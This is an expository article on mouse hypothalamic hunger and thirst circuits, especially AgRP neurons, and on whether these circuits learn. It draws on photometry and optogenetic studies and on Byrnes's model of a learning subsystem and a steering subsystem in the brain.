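# Learning and plasticity in the brain's hunger, thirst and satiety circuits

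## How the brain controls hunger and thirst

The hypothalamus is a small region at the base of the brain that regulates eating, drinking, energy expenditure, body temperature, sleep and much else. Most of what biologists know about its role in hunger and thirst comes from mice, in which small groups of hypothalamic neurons can make a well-fed animal eat or a well-watered one drink. Textbooks usually describe these neurons as parts of an inborn regulator that detects a shortage of energy or water, produces hunger or thirst, and quietens once the animal has made up the shortage. Experiments over the past decade have shown that experience also changes how the neurons fire and connect. Biologists don't yet know whether the circuits themselves learn or only receive the results of learning elsewhere in the brain.

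### Negative feedback

Physiologists have long applied the principle of a household thermostat to the hypothalamus. A thermostat set to 20 °C measures the room's temperature and turns the heating on when the room is colder than that. When the room reaches 20 °C, the heating goes off. Engineers call this negative feedback because the heat reduces the gap that switched the heating on. The value the system maintains, here 20 °C, is its set point. A homeostatic controller in the body similarly senses a variable, such as energy stores or blood concentration, and acts to keep it within bounds.

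The classical account explains hunger and thirst almost entirely by feedback, which responds to a disturbance only after it has occurred, as a thermostat turns on the heating after a room has cooled. Kim, Madara and colleagues (2021), in *Neural basis for regulation of vasopressin secretion by anticipated disturbances in osmolality*, contrast this with feedforward control, which responds before the disturbance arrives, as a person might turn up the heating after hearing a forecast of frost.

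### The hunger circuit

The arcuate nucleus, a cluster of cells on the floor of the hypothalamus, contains two intermingled populations of neurons with opposite effects on eating. AgRP neurons drive eating and are named after agouti-related protein, which they release along with neuropeptide Y and the inhibitory transmitter GABA. POMC neurons are named after pro-opiomelanocortin, a large protein that they cut into smaller messengers. One of these activates the melanocortin-4 receptor on cells elsewhere in the hypothalamus, which lowers food intake and raises energy expenditure. Agouti-related protein blocks the same receptor, and AgRP neurons also inhibit POMC neurons directly. Both populations respond to glucose and several hormones in the blood, as Luquet, Perez and colleagues (2005) describe in *NPY/AgRP Neurons Are Essential for Feeding in Adult Mice*.

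The hormone leptin links this circuit to the body's energy stores. Fat cells release it, so its level falls as an animal loses fat. AgRP neurons carry leptin receptors, and according to the review *Understanding how discrete populations of hypothalamic neurons orchestrate complicated behavioral states*, they become less active and make less of their appetite-promoting messengers when leptin binds. In *Identification of a GABAergic neural circuit governing leptin signaling deficiency-induced obesity*, researchers deleted the leptin receptor from the AgRP neurons of mice, which then ate 44.5 per cent more than control animals and gained weight.

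Ghrelin has the opposite effect to leptin and acts on a shorter timescale. The stomach releases it, and it activates AgRP neurons. Its level rises before meals. During a fast, leptin falls and ghrelin rises, so AgRP neurons become steadily more active. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* describes these neurons as a key part of a negative feedback loop that links the need for energy to eating.

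AgRP neurons act largely on their neighbours within the hypothalamus. Three regions recur in the experiments:

- The paraventricular nucleus carries many melanocortin-4 receptors. Activity there restrains eating, and AgRP neurons inhibit it. The nucleus also controls the release of several hormones.
- The lateral hypothalamus is a mixed region, with cells that take part in seeking food and in consuming it.
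- The dorsomedial nucleus contains leptin-sensitive cells, exchanges connections with the arcuate nucleus, and contributes to the control of eating, body temperature and daily rhythms.

*From identity to function* (Littleton, Tadross and Yeo, 2025) reviews a project that traced the complete axons of 7,180 hypothalamic neurons in male mice. POMC neurons sent substantial projections to the midbrain and brainstem, while AgRP neurons mostly stayed within the hypothalamus. A single AgRP neuron could reach several targets there, although earlier work had suggested that each served mainly one.

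The same review gives a reason to be cautious about applying these findings to people. Mice and primates both have AgRP neurons, but when Littleton and his co-authors' group compared atlases of the mouse and human hypothalamus, a third of the well-represented human neuron types in three central regions, including the arcuate nucleus, had no mouse counterpart. Almost all the evidence on how these circuits behave from moment to moment comes from mice.

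### The thirst circuit

Thirst neurons sit in the lamina terminalis, a thin sheet of tissue at the front of the third ventricle, one of the brain's fluid-filled cavities. The sheet contains the subfornical organ, the organum vasculosum and, between them, the median preoptic nucleus. The subfornical organ and the organum vasculosum lack the barrier that separates most brain tissue from the blood, so their cells are directly exposed to it. The search for the brain's thirst sensor goes back to the 1950s, when physiologists infused salt into the brains of goats, as *Circadian Rhythms of the Hypothalamus* recounts.

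Thirst neurons mainly detect osmolality, the concentration of dissolved particles in the blood, which rises when an animal loses water or eats salt. *The organum vasculosum of the lamina terminalis and subfornical organ* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2023) describes one mechanical way they do this. Concentrated fluid draws water out of the neuron, the neuron shrinks, and its internal scaffolding pushes open a channel in the membrane, which makes the cell more likely to fire. Neighbouring glial cells, the brain's support cells, have separate sensors for sodium. Thirst neurons also respond to angiotensin II, a hormone that promotes drinking.

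When the body loses water, signals travel through the thalamus to the insular and cingulate cortex, where they give rise to thirst, and the animal drinks, replacing the lost water. Other signals reach neurons in the paraventricular and supraoptic nuclei that make vasopressin. These cells release the hormone into the bloodstream from the pituitary gland, and it limits further water loss by causing the kidneys to reabsorb water that would otherwise leave as urine.

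### How researchers record and control these cells

Most of the experiments depend on targeting one type of neuron among many. Researchers breed mice in which only that type makes an enzyme called Cre, then inject a virus carrying a gene that works only in cells containing Cre. What they can do next depends on which gene they choose.

For fibre photometry, the gene codes for a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters an active neuron, and a thin optical fibre collects the light while the animal moves about. The method detects changes within seconds, but it averages over many cells and does not count their impulses. It also cannot establish that the activity causes the behaviour. Movement can disturb the signal, so Kim and colleagues repeated their recordings with a fluorescent protein insensitive to calcium, and saw no response to eating or drinking.

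Optogenetics uses channelrhodopsin, a channel that opens in light, so that a laser can make chosen neurons fire at exact moments. Researchers can test a single pathway by aiming the light at the neurons' axons in one region. These experiments can show that activity in a group of cells is enough to produce a behaviour, but not that the cells normally fire that way, since the laser may impose a stronger or more uniform pattern than any the brain generates.

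Chemogenetics similarly controls neurons, but with a drug. In *Rapid, reversible activation of AgRP neurons drives feeding behavior in mice*, Krashes, Koda and colleagues (2011) used receptors engineered to bind clozapine-N-oxide, an otherwise inert drug, instead of the body's own transmitter. One version of the receptor excites the cell and another silences it. A single injection can act for hours, so the method suits studies of meals and body weight but can't imitate a change that lasts seconds.

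In slice recording, a researcher keeps a thin slice of brain alive outside the animal and touches a neuron with a fine glass electrode, which measures the cell's voltage or the currents arriving at its synapses. This is the most direct of the four ways to find out whether a synapse exists and whether it has grown stronger or weaker. But the slice is cut off from the animal's blood supply, gut and senses, and the recording alone cannot show how a change in the synapse affects behaviour.

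The methods are most informative when combined. Kim and colleagues used a drug to silence the median preoptic nucleus and organum vasculosum, both parts of the lamina terminalis, in thirsty mice while recording vasopressin neurons by photometry. The neurons' baseline activity fell, as expected if the lamina terminalis drives them, and the mice took longer to start drinking.

### Switching hunger neurons on and removing them

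AgRP neurons are called "hunger neurons" because activating them makes fed mice seek and eat food. Krashes and colleagues gave fed mice the activating drug during the day, when mice normally eat little, and in the first half hour they ate nearly four times as much as controls. In a task that required more and more nose pokes for each pellet, fed mice with active AgRP neurons persisted about as long as mice that had fasted for 24 hours. Activating the neurons also made mice search and dig for hours when there was no food in the cage, but this extra activity disappeared when food was present.

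After five days of stimulation by twice-daily injections, the mice had gained 4.6 grams, 2.9 of them fat. When the injections stopped, they ate less than usual and lost all the added weight within five days. Krashes and colleagues took this as strong support for a body-weight set point, though rival models explain the return to the earlier weight differently.

Optogenetic experiments support these findings. *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training* (2011) reports that activating as few as 800 AgRP neurons made mice eat voraciously within minutes, and that the effect grew with the number of neurons and the frequency of the light pulses. The mice needed no training, and they ate but did not drink. Stimulating POMC neurons reduced food intake and body weight. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*,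 Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) used light to stimulate only the AgRP axons in a single target region for an hour before offering food. Stimulation in the paraventricular nucleus raised food intake over the next hour from 0.11 to 0.55 grams, and stimulation in the lateral hypothalamus raised it from 0.21 to 0.60 grams. When the same group stimulated thirst neurons in the subfornical organ with water available, mice licked the spout 508 times on average, compared with 3 for controls.

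The evidence from removing AgRP neurons is less consistent, because the effect depends on the animal's age. Luquet and colleagues engineered mice so that diphtheria toxin would kill only their AgRP neurons. Adults given two doses were eating less than a fifth of their normal amount within five days, and they lost about 20 per cent of their body weight. They could still drink, and feeding them by hand kept them alive, so the problem was with eating itself. Mice that lost about 85 per cent of the same cells as newborns ate normally and grew up only 11 per cent lighter than their littermates, presumably because the developing brain had compensated. The group suspected that the adults starved because AgRP neurons were no longer there to restrain melanocortin signalling. *Starvation after AgRP neuron ablation is independent of melanocortin signaling* (2008) confirmed that adult mice starve within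 a week, but ruled out that explanation.

More recent work conflicts with the starvation result. The review *Hypothalamic GABAergic neurons* describes an experiment in which removing nearly all AgRP neurons from adult mice did not change their everyday eating or body weight, though the mice lost much of their usual surge of eating after a fast. *AgRP neuron hyperactivity drives hyperglycemia in a mouse model* found that in mice lacking leptin, permanently silencing these neurons also reduced eating after an overnight fast but had no effect on food intake or weight over ten weeks.

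The damage caused by sudden cell death may explain the conflict. Krashes and colleagues point out that rapidly destroying AgRP neurons in adults comes with gliosis, a reaction of the support cells to injury, and that slower loss of the neurons had little effect in earlier studies. They avoided the problem by silencing the living cells for a few hours at nightfall, when mice normally begin to eat, and food intake dropped. AgRP neurons therefore contribute to normal eating and can drive it powerfully, but the claim that an adult mouse cannot eat without them looks much weaker than it did in 2005.

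### The vocabulary of conditioning

Food in the mouth makes a dog salivate without any training. Psychologists call the food an unconditioned stimulus and the salivation an unconditioned response. If a tone regularly comes just before the food, the dog begins to salivate at the tone. This is Pavlovian conditioning, in which a signal gains a new effect because it predicted something that mattered to the animal. The tone is now a learned cue, and salivation at the tone is a conditioned response. If the tone then sounds repeatedly without food, the response fades, which is called extinction. The response often comes back after a rest, so extinction seems to suppress the old association more than erase it.

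A place can serve as a cue for eating. In *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice*, fed mice spent training sessions in a particular setting while light activated their AgRP neurons for 20 minutes and then went off. The mice ate more during those sessions. Later, in the same setting without the light, they showed a conditioned feeding response that control mice lacked.

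In instrumental conditioning, by contrast, the animal has to do something to get the food, such as poke its nose into a hole. Stimulating AgRP neurons makes mice eat without either kind of training. Chen and colleagues saw this on the first trial in every mouse.

### What the classical account predicts

In the classical account, as Chen and colleagues summarise it, when a mouse goes without food overnight, its leptin and ghrelin levels shift gradually and its AgRP neurons become more active, which drives it to look for food. The neurons quieten and the desire to eat subsides only after eating has restored the hormones to their earlier levels.

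If these neurons follow the blood alone, photometry should show AgRP activity climbing over hours of fasting, staying high when the mouse finds food and takes its first bites, and then declining as the gut absorbs nutrients. The sight or smell of food should make no difference, because neither changes the hormones in the blood. Thirst neurons should show a similar lag. Kim and colleagues report that a mouse's blood begins to dilute appreciably only 10 to 15 minutes after it starts drinking, so the neurons should stay active for at least that long.

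It is well established that AgRP neurons, which drive hunger, become more active during fasting. *Neural circuits regulating activity-based anorexia* cites photometry studies in which food deprivation progressively increased their activity. The first recordings in awake mice showed this activity dropping within seconds of the animal detecting food, which conflicts with the classical account that hunger neurons quieten slowly, after nutrients are in the body.

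## What counts as learning in a controller

The rapid drop in AgRP activity when a mouse detects food might be inborn, or the mouse might have had to find out what food looks and smells like. The word "learning" is too loose to settle which, because people use it for at least four things:

- Anticipation is a change in activity that comes before the bodily change it prepares for.
- Plasticity is any lasting change in neurons or synapses that particular conditions cause.
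- Associative learning is acquiring a link between events because they occurred together, as in conditioning.
- Learning from scratch is learning by a system whose outputs are useless at first and become useful through experience. The term comes from Steven Byrnes's essay *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026).

### Three thermostats

A manufacturer could program a thermostat to start the heating at four in the afternoon whenever frost is forecast for that evening. This is feedforward control. The thermostat anticipates the cold, but ten years of forecasts would change nothing inside it. Woods and Ramsay (2007), in *Homeostasis*, argue that most biologists now expect organisms to use such control whenever they can. An early response is therefore ordinary for a controller and is not, on its own, evidence of learning.

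Another thermostat has a dial that moves up by half a degree after every cold winter. If it starts at 20 °C, it keeps the house at 22 °C after four cold winters. This device is plastic because each cold winter has a lasting effect on its setting. But it doesn't predict anything or associate one event with another, and it stores all its experience as a single number.

Now take a thermostat that learns the household's habits. It records how often somebody was at home during each of the week's 168 hours. After a month it turns the heating on at half past five on Tuesdays, because people usually come in at six. It has linked a time to an event that kept happening then, which is associative learning. It uses this link to anticipate the event, but its target temperature is still 20 °C.

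Only part of the thermostat also learns from scratch. Its table of hours was blank when the device left the factory and useless for the first few weeks, but the thermostat as a whole kept the house at 20 °C from the first evening. Similarly, a hypothalamic circuit that works at birth cannot, as a whole, learn from scratch, but it might contain a part that does.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, divides the brain in two according to which parts learn from scratch. The Learning Subsystem, which does, consists of the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, defined broadly to include the hippocampus and part of the amygdala. It makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume. The Steering Subsystem is the rest, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and is active and useful from birth. It runs inborn reactions and sends the Learning Subsystem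 the rewards and other signals that determine what that subsystem learns to do.

Byrnes's *Re SMTM* (2025) illustrates the arrangement with a full bladder. Stretch receptors in the bladder send signals to a controller in the Steering Subsystem, which acts on the body directly, perhaps by relaxing the bladder wall. The controller also sends three signals upwards. One produces the conscious feeling of needing to urinate, another makes that feeling unpleasant and relief pleasant, and the third makes it hard to think about anything else. In this account, the controller supplies the goal but contains no information about bathrooms. The person looks for one using what the Learning Subsystem has learned about buildings and doors.

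A brain that learns from scratch need not start as a blank slate, because genes can supply the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and the speed at which different regions learn. Similarly, engineers build artificial image-recognition networks with a bias towards patterns among neighbouring pixels, but the weights start out random and the network recognises nothing until it is trained. What is learned also need not come from the outside world. Byrnes imagines a bird born with a sense of what a good song sounds like but no ability to sing one. By trial and error, it could learn to produce a song that biologists would rightly call innate.

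The division is a hypothesis that neuroscientists have not settled on. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides hold that the cortex contains inborn specialised modules, which is incompatible with a cortex that starts out useless. One reader of Byrnes's essay asked when the brain's starting state is, given that neurons are already active while the brain is still growing and pruning connections. Byrnes replied that the test is whether a program that did the same useful computations as the cortex, for the same reasons, would look like a learning-from-scratch algorithm. This makes the claim clearer, but nobody can run the test yet.

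Some support comes from counts of cell types. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Chen and Macosko (2026) point out that recent atlases of the mouse brain find the greatest variety of neurons in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex, striatum and cerebellum have far more neurons, but mostly repeat the same few types. Chen and Macosko argue that a general-purpose learner can grow by copying its parts, whereas each inborn reaction needs its own specialised hardware. They thank Byrnes for the idea of the two subsystems, so they did not reach this conclusion independently, although the atlas data are independent of him. A great variety of cell types is good evidence that evolution specified a region in detail, but much weaker evidence that its cells cannot learn.

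### Counting the values that change

Nobody in this debate claims that the hypothalamus never changes. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a magazine essay explaining Byrnes's model to general readers, calls the Steering Subsystem "relatively static" and says that the Learning Subsystem can rewire itself far more. Byrnes defines learning by the kind of change instead of the amount. He points out that nearly every algorithm has values that change as it runs, including a one-line program that adds 1 to a number. He calls such values "idiosyncratic mutable variables" when one or a few of them sit inside an otherwise innate circuit.

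He offers two tests for telling these variables apart from learning from scratch. The first is how many values change in response to experience, which may be millions in a learning algorithm and as few as one in an innate circuit. The second is whether a bigger version of the system would work better after training. The thermostat that learns habits passes both. If it tracked quarter-hours instead of hours and kept a separate record for each of five rooms, it would hold 3,360 values and, with enough data, heat the house more accurately. Enlarging the cold-winter dial has no clear meaning, because ten dials would still have to set one temperature.

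Byrnes's main example is a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus in which a connection strengthens when the animal wins a fight. The stronger the connection, the more aggressive the mouse. In effect, the connection's strength is a count of victories, which is used by the inborn rule "if you have won many fights, be more aggressive." He similarly interprets a rat circuit that raises the appetite for salt after repeated dangerous shortages.

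His third example has a few more values. The superior colliculus, in the brainstem, holds one map each of what the animal sees, what it hears and where its eyes can move. The maps must line up for the animal to look straight at the source of a noise, and they can realign when prism glasses displace everything it sees. Byrnes says he does not know the details, but he guesses that an error signal shifts a map slightly whenever the eyes land off target. If each correction stretches or slides a map horizontally and vertically, that takes four values per map, and lining up two maps with the third takes eight.

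Chen and Macosko make a similar distinction. They write that puberty, body fat and social dominance can change the strength of competing drives. They compare this to updating the variables in "business logic", the part of a program that carries out specific rules such as a tax code, and contrast it with the gradual adjustment of weights by which a neural network learns.

The biochemistry of a synapse does not show which of the two kinds of change has occurred, because, as Byrnes notes, the same mechanism could serve a learning algorithm in one region and a counter in another. A slice recording that finds strengthened synapses in the hypothalamus therefore shows plasticity, but not what the synapses are for.

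### A grey case: taste aversion

Byrnes accepts that a change could in principle fall between the two kinds, but he says that every case he has looked into was clearly one or the other. He was less sure in a reply to a reader, where he named the superior colliculus and conditioned taste aversion as possible learning algorithms in the brainstem, or at least as borderline cases.

In conditioned taste aversion, an animal that falls ill after eating something new avoids that taste afterwards. The animal can learn to avoid one taste and still eat another, so the memory must hold a separate value for each and looks more like a database than a counter. Byrnes guessed that this database is in the brainstem or hypothalamus, and said he would be surprised to find it in the telencephalon, the large division of the brain that includes the cortex. If he is right, the Steering Subsystem contains something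 very like a learning algorithm.

But much of the evidence points to the cortex. *Extensive Lesions in Rat Insular Cortex Significantly Disrupt Taste Sensitivity to NaCl* describes earlier experiments in which rats learned an aversion, had the taste area of the insular cortex surgically destroyed on both sides, and then showed almost no sign of the aversion. According to the review *The Insula and Taste Learning*, inactivating the region with drugs also causes amnesia for the aversion. *Cortico-amygdala interaction determines the insular cortical neurons involved in taste memory retrieval* (Abe, Kuroda and colleagues, 2020) adds that the level of the protein CREB determines which cells in the insular cortex encode the memory. This finding is hard to explain if the cortex only relays taste signals to a memory store elsewhere.

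It is still unclear where taste aversions are learned. Rats without the taste cortex can sometimes still learn a new aversion, and the researchers who ran the lesion study doubt that the taste area alone is the critical site. *Taste Processing* describes a network that runs from the brainstem through the lateral hypothalamus and amygdala to the insular cortex, in which the role of each part is not fully understood. *A midbrain circuit for high-fat-food induced conditioned taste aversion*, published in 2026, still describes the circuitry as incompletely worked out. Byrnes's theory would gain support if his guess about the location proved wrong, because the theory predicts that databases are in the cortex.

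### An objection from the aggression circuit

The strongest challenge to the two-subsystem model comes from recordings of hypothalamic neurons that change what they respond to. *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression* reviews two such experiments on neurons that drive male mice to attack. In one, the neurons of sexually inexperienced males responded similarly to males and females. After brief sexual experience, the responses to males and females became distinct, but only once the animals had begun to mount and fight. In the other, mice learned to poke their noses into a hole for the chance to attack another mouse. The neurons hardly responded to the poke early in training, but became more active before, during and after the poke once the mice had learned the task. The review concludes that these neurons' responses are "constantly updated" rather than fixed, as they would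 be in a hardwired circuit.

Set out step by step, the objection runs:

1. Hypothalamic neurons come to respond to arbitrary cues.
2. A circuit whose responses change with experience learns.
3. A circuit that learns is not a fixed controller.
4. So the clean division between a subsystem that learns and one that steers fails.

Premise 1 seems well supported, at least for the aggression neurons, because evolution could not have prepared a mouse for a hole in the wall of a laboratory cage.

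Premise 2 is ambiguous. Suppose the table of household habits is stored in a phone, which signals an ordinary thermostat to start early. An engineer who measured only the thermostat would see it begin to respond to Tuesday afternoons, although nothing inside it had changed. Similarly, the cortex or striatum might learn that a poke brings an opponent and send that prediction to the aggression neurons through an existing, unchanged connection. Alternatively, the synapses onto the aggression neurons might themselves have grown stronger. Recordings of the neurons' activity would look the same in both cases, but the hypothalamic circuit has learned something only in the second.

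Silencing an input to a hypothalamic neuron doesn't show where learning occurred, because the learned response would disappear whether training had changed the input's firing or the synapse. Researchers need to measure both the firing and the synapse before and after training. If the input neurons fire differently in response to the cue, at least some of the learning happened upstream of the synapse. If an identical pulse of light to their axons produces a larger current in the hypothalamic neuron after training, the synapse has changed. Both changes can occur together. A synapse between a cortical axon and a hypothalamic neuron belongs to both subsystems, so attributing its learning to one of them is partly a matter of labelling.

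Whether premise 3 holds depends on which part of the controller changes. The thermostat that learns habits still holds the house at 20 °C. The mouse that wins fights becomes more aggressive, but the inborn rule behind that change stays the same. A controller can be plastic and still count as fixed if "fixed" means that its rules and goals don't change. If it means that no value inside the controller ever changes, hardly any controller in a living body is fixed.

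So the objection fails as a general argument, but it could still succeed if researchers found a hypothalamic circuit that stored many separate associations in its own synapses, or an experience that changed the value a controller defends. The second finding could involve a single number and easily be classed as an idiosyncratic mutable variable, yet the change could matter more to the animal than a thousand learned cues.

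### Four questions for the evidence

The argument turns on four questions, and the three thermostats answer them differently.

| Question | Weather forecast | Cold winters | Household habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the response acquired? | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Where is the change stored? | No change to store | In the dial | In the table of hours |
| 3. How many independent values can it hold? | None | One | 168 |
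| 4. Does it alter what the controller defends, or only when and how strongly it acts? | No change | What it defends | Only when it acts |

For hunger and thirst, answering the first question requires comparing animals that have encountered a cue with animals of the same age that have not. The ages must match because some responses appear as the brain matures, even without the experience being tested. Answering the second question requires the two-sided comparison described above, which few experiments carry out in full.

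The number of values a circuit stores is easy to get wrong, because it can differ from the number of synapses that change. If a thousand synapses all strengthen together after a fast, they store only one value. To show that a circuit stores more than one, researchers have to train an animal on several cues and find that its response to one can change while its responses to the others stay the same.

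The fourth, a change in what the controller defends, is hard to measure directly. A household thermostat uses some other physical quantity to represent its target temperature, as Oxford University Press' *Box Extension 10.3* explains, but the brain may have no single quantity that does this. AgRP neurons respond to several hormones at once, and Byrnes argues that they clearly take part in feedback control without containing a distinct set point or a part that compares it with the current state. The surest evidence therefore comes from the whole animal. If experience has changed what the controller defends, the animal should settle at a new body weight and return to it after researchers raise or lower its weight. Body weight should stay where it was if experience has changed only the timing or size of meals.

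## How hunger neurons respond to learned food cues

In 2015, three research groups published the recordings that revealed the rapid drop in AgRP activity. Their experiments give some evidence on how much of this response is learned. The recordings also raised a problem that did not arise under the classical account. Activating these neurons makes mice eat, yet their activity drops before a natural meal begins.

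### Activity falls before the first bite

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, used fibre photometry to record from ten mice that had fasted overnight. When the experimenters put a pellet of chow in the cage, the fluorescence of the AgRP neurons began to fall at once, and five minutes later it was 37 per cent lower. The fall had a time constant of 20 seconds, so it was roughly 95 per cent complete after a minute. The group estimated from video when each mouse took its first bite, and on average 96 per cent of the fall had happened by then. POMC neurons in five other mice became more active over the same period.

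These percentages refer to fluorescence, an indirect measure of firing. In brain slices, the group found that fluorescence rose in proportion to the number of impulses a neuron fired. In a living brain, however, some of the fluorescence is unrelated to firing, so when fluorescence falls by 37 per cent, firing could have fallen by more.

A rubber stopper about the size of a chow pellet hardly changed the signal. The response to food depended on how hungry the mouse was, what the food was and whether the mouse could reach it:

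| Mouse | Food | Change in AgRP fluorescence | Time after food appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fasted | Chow | −37% | 5 minutes |
| Fasted | Peanut butter | −54% | 5 minutes |
| Fed | Chow | −5% (no clear difference from the stopper) | 5 minutes |
| Fed | Peanut butter | −24% | 5 minutes |
| Fasted | Peanut butter in sight but out of reach | −39% | 2 minutes |
| Fasted | Peanut butter under the cage, smell only | −12% | 1 minute |

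Chow had no further effect on hunger neuron activity in mice that had just received peanut butter, but peanut butter still lowered activity after chow. When the mice could only smell the peanut butter, activity returned to its starting level within eight minutes.

When the experimenters removed the chow after two minutes, the neurons' activity rose again, but more slowly than it had fallen, with a time constant of 258 seconds compared with 15. When they removed it after 30 minutes, activity recovered less, probably because the mice had by then eaten enough to reduce their hunger.

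In another experiment, an injection of the hormone ghrelin raised AgRP fluorescence by 71 per cent within five minutes, and it stayed high for the rest of the recording if the mice got no food. When the mice received chow 20 minutes after the injection, the fluorescence dropped by 29 per cent within two minutes. A hormone could hardly have acted so fast, so information about the food must have reached the neurons through their synapses.

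Chen and colleagues proposed that the fall in activity ends the search for food once the animal has found some. Zachary Knight, who led the work, said in a news release from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2015) that drugs aimed at these neurons might affect the decision to go to the grocery store more than the decision to take the next bite. *A food-sensitive olfactory circuit drives anticipatory satiety* raises another possibility, that food cues begin to suppress appetite before the meal, much as they trigger saliva and gastric juice.

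### What individual neurons do

Photometry cannot show whether all AgRP neurons become less active or only most of them. In *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking*, Mandelblat-Cerf, Ramesh and colleagues (2015) recorded impulses from single cells in the arcuate nucleus, using bundles of fine wires placed alongside an optical fibre. They had given the AgRP neurons channelrhodopsin, so they could identify these cells by their firing in response to flashes of light. In mice with unlimited food, the neurons fired 1.4 times a second in the morning, after a night's eating, and 7.6 times a second in the afternoon. The classical account predicts this slow rise over a day with few meals.

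The group then kept five mice at 85 to 90 per cent of their normal weight and trained them for a few days to lick a spout for liquid food with their heads held still. In each recording session the spout appeared up to 15 minutes before food came out, so the response to the spout could be separated from the response to eating. Of 22 AgRP neurons, 7 fired more slowly after the spout appeared and 1 fired faster. In the first five minutes of eating, 14 fired more slowly and 5 fired faster. The neurons' starting rates varied so much that the average rate across all 22 did not fall significantly, so the finding depends on comparing each neuron's rate with its own starting rate.

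Only a third of the neurons responded to the spout, although the photometry signal had fallen in every mouse that saw food. Some neurons may have slowed before the recording began, because the mice could already tell from being fixed in the apparatus that food was coming. The group may also have mistaken a few other cells for AgRP neurons, or the neurons may differ from one another. In *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, Betley, Xu and colleagues (2015) measured calcium in individual AgRP neurons and found that almost all of the cells that responded to food became less active.

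Food only partly reduces the activity of AgRP neurons, so calling them "silenced" goes too far. Between 15 and 45 minutes into the meal, the neurons that Mandelblat-Cerf and colleagues recorded still fired about 5.9 times a second, four times the morning rate in mice with unlimited food.

### How ghrelin affects the response

Chow lowers AgRP neuron activity in hungry mice but not in fed ones, so hunger must somehow prepare the neurons to respond. Ghrelin is an obvious candidate because it rises during a fast. Hu and colleagues (2023) bred mice whose AgRP neurons lacked the ghrelin receptor (*Ghrelin signalling in AgRP neurons links metabolic state to the sensory regulation*). Injecting these mice with ghrelin did not activate the neurons or increase eating. After a six-hour fast, the mice also took twice as long as normal mice to find a buried piece of breakfast cereal.

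The group fasted both kinds of mice for 14 hours and gave each a 50-milligram pellet of peanut butter, which every mouse ate. AgRP activity fell less in the mice without the receptor. The difference was significant in the first two minutes after a mouse touched the pellet, but not in the 20 seconds before, so most of it arose after the mouse reached the food. So and colleagues conclude that ghrelin both signals hunger and adjusts how strongly the neurons respond to what the animal senses. A simpler possible explanation is that, without ghrelin's effect, the neurons were less active after the fast and so had less far to fall. Photometry cannot exclude this because it measures changes from a starting level, not the level itself.

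A wooden dowel, which the group used as a control because mice like to chew it, also lowered AgRP activity in fasted normal mice. This conflicts with the earlier rubber stopper result. Novelty may explain the difference, because Chen's group had let its mice get used to the stopper, whereas the dowel was new. In other experiments that So and colleagues cite, the neurons became less active when mice felt painful heat, moved from cold to warmth, stopped running or returned to their mothers. A fall in AgRP activity therefore does not prove that a mouse has recognised food.

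### Which part of the response is learned

Chen and colleagues saw the response to chow in every mouse's first trial and concluded that it needs no prior training. It does not need experimental training, but laboratory mice live on chow, and the experimenters had also put peanut butter in the home cages before testing. The mice could have learned the smell of both foods by eating them before the first trial, and the recordings don't rule that out.

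Chocolate was a better test because the mice had never encountered it. It lowered their AgRP activity in the first trial, which suggests that some smells or tastes can lower this activity without experience of that particular food. But a mouse that knows peanut butter may treat another sweet, fatty food as similar. The response also became faster, with its time constant falling from 40 seconds in the first trial to 17 seconds in the fourth. Experience may have changed the link between the smell of chocolate and its value, or only how quickly the mice went over to inspect it.

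The response to the lickspout is the clearest candidate for a learned response, although traces of liquid food on the spout could have given off a smell. Mandelblat-Cerf and colleagues recorded the neurons only after training, so they could not watch the response develop. Later work cited by So and colleagues found that a cue lowered AgRP activity more if it had previously come with calories. The response to a cue also weakens when calories stop following it (extinction).

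So at least part of the response is learned, which answers the first of the four questions about learning in a controller. Part of it is probably inborn too, but measuring how much would require mice that had never smelled or eaten solid food.

The number of values the learning involves is harder to determine. AgRP neurons responded differently to chow, peanut butter and chocolate, so some part of the brain must distinguish these foods and attach a value to each. Chen and colleagues called this a "food memory" and placed it upstream of the AgRP neurons, in the circuit that signals to them. Their recordings are compatible with this, but they measured only the AgRP population's total activity, which could reflect a value retrieved from a large store elsewhere. Finding such a store would require tracing the neurons that deliver the signal.

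### How neurons that quieten can still cause eating

If AgRP neurons drive eating but their activity falls before the first bite, something must keep the animal eating through the meal. Researchers have suggested several explanations.

Chen and colleagues thought it unlikely that eating is driven mainly by a minority of AgRP neurons that become more active when food appears while the rest go quiet. They recorded from AgRP axons in the paraventricular nucleus, one of the pathways most strongly linked to eating, and found that activity there also fell, by 21 per cent for chow and 30 per cent for peanut butter. Mandelblat-Cerf and colleagues suggested instead that the drop ends the search for food, while the remaining firing sustains the drive to eat it.

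Another proposal was that mice learn from experience to always eat the food they find. Finding food lowers a mouse's AgRP activity and hunger, but both rise again if it doesn't eat. After this happens enough times, the mouse would learn to eat whenever it finds food. Chen and Knight (2016) described the problem in their review, *Making sense of the sensory regulation of hunger neurons*, and suggested another idea, that the neurons might send a signal that outlasts their own firing.

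In 2016 Chen and colleagues tested this idea by stimulating the AgRP neurons of fed mice only before food arrived, as in their experiments on single target regions. This imitates the natural sequence, in which the neurons are most active before the animal finds food. One minute of stimulation raised food intake over the next hour from 0.14 to 0.34 grams. Intake increased with longer stimulation up to about 30 minutes, after which the mice ate nearly as much as they did after an overnight fast. The mice ate larger meals but not more meals. Delaying the food until half an hour after stimulation ended reduced the effect only modestly.

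The mice would also work for food in this state. After an hour of stimulation, they averaged 223 presses on a lever that delivered pellets and 28 on an identical lever that delivered nothing. The drive to seek food, like the drive to eat it, had outlasted the firing.

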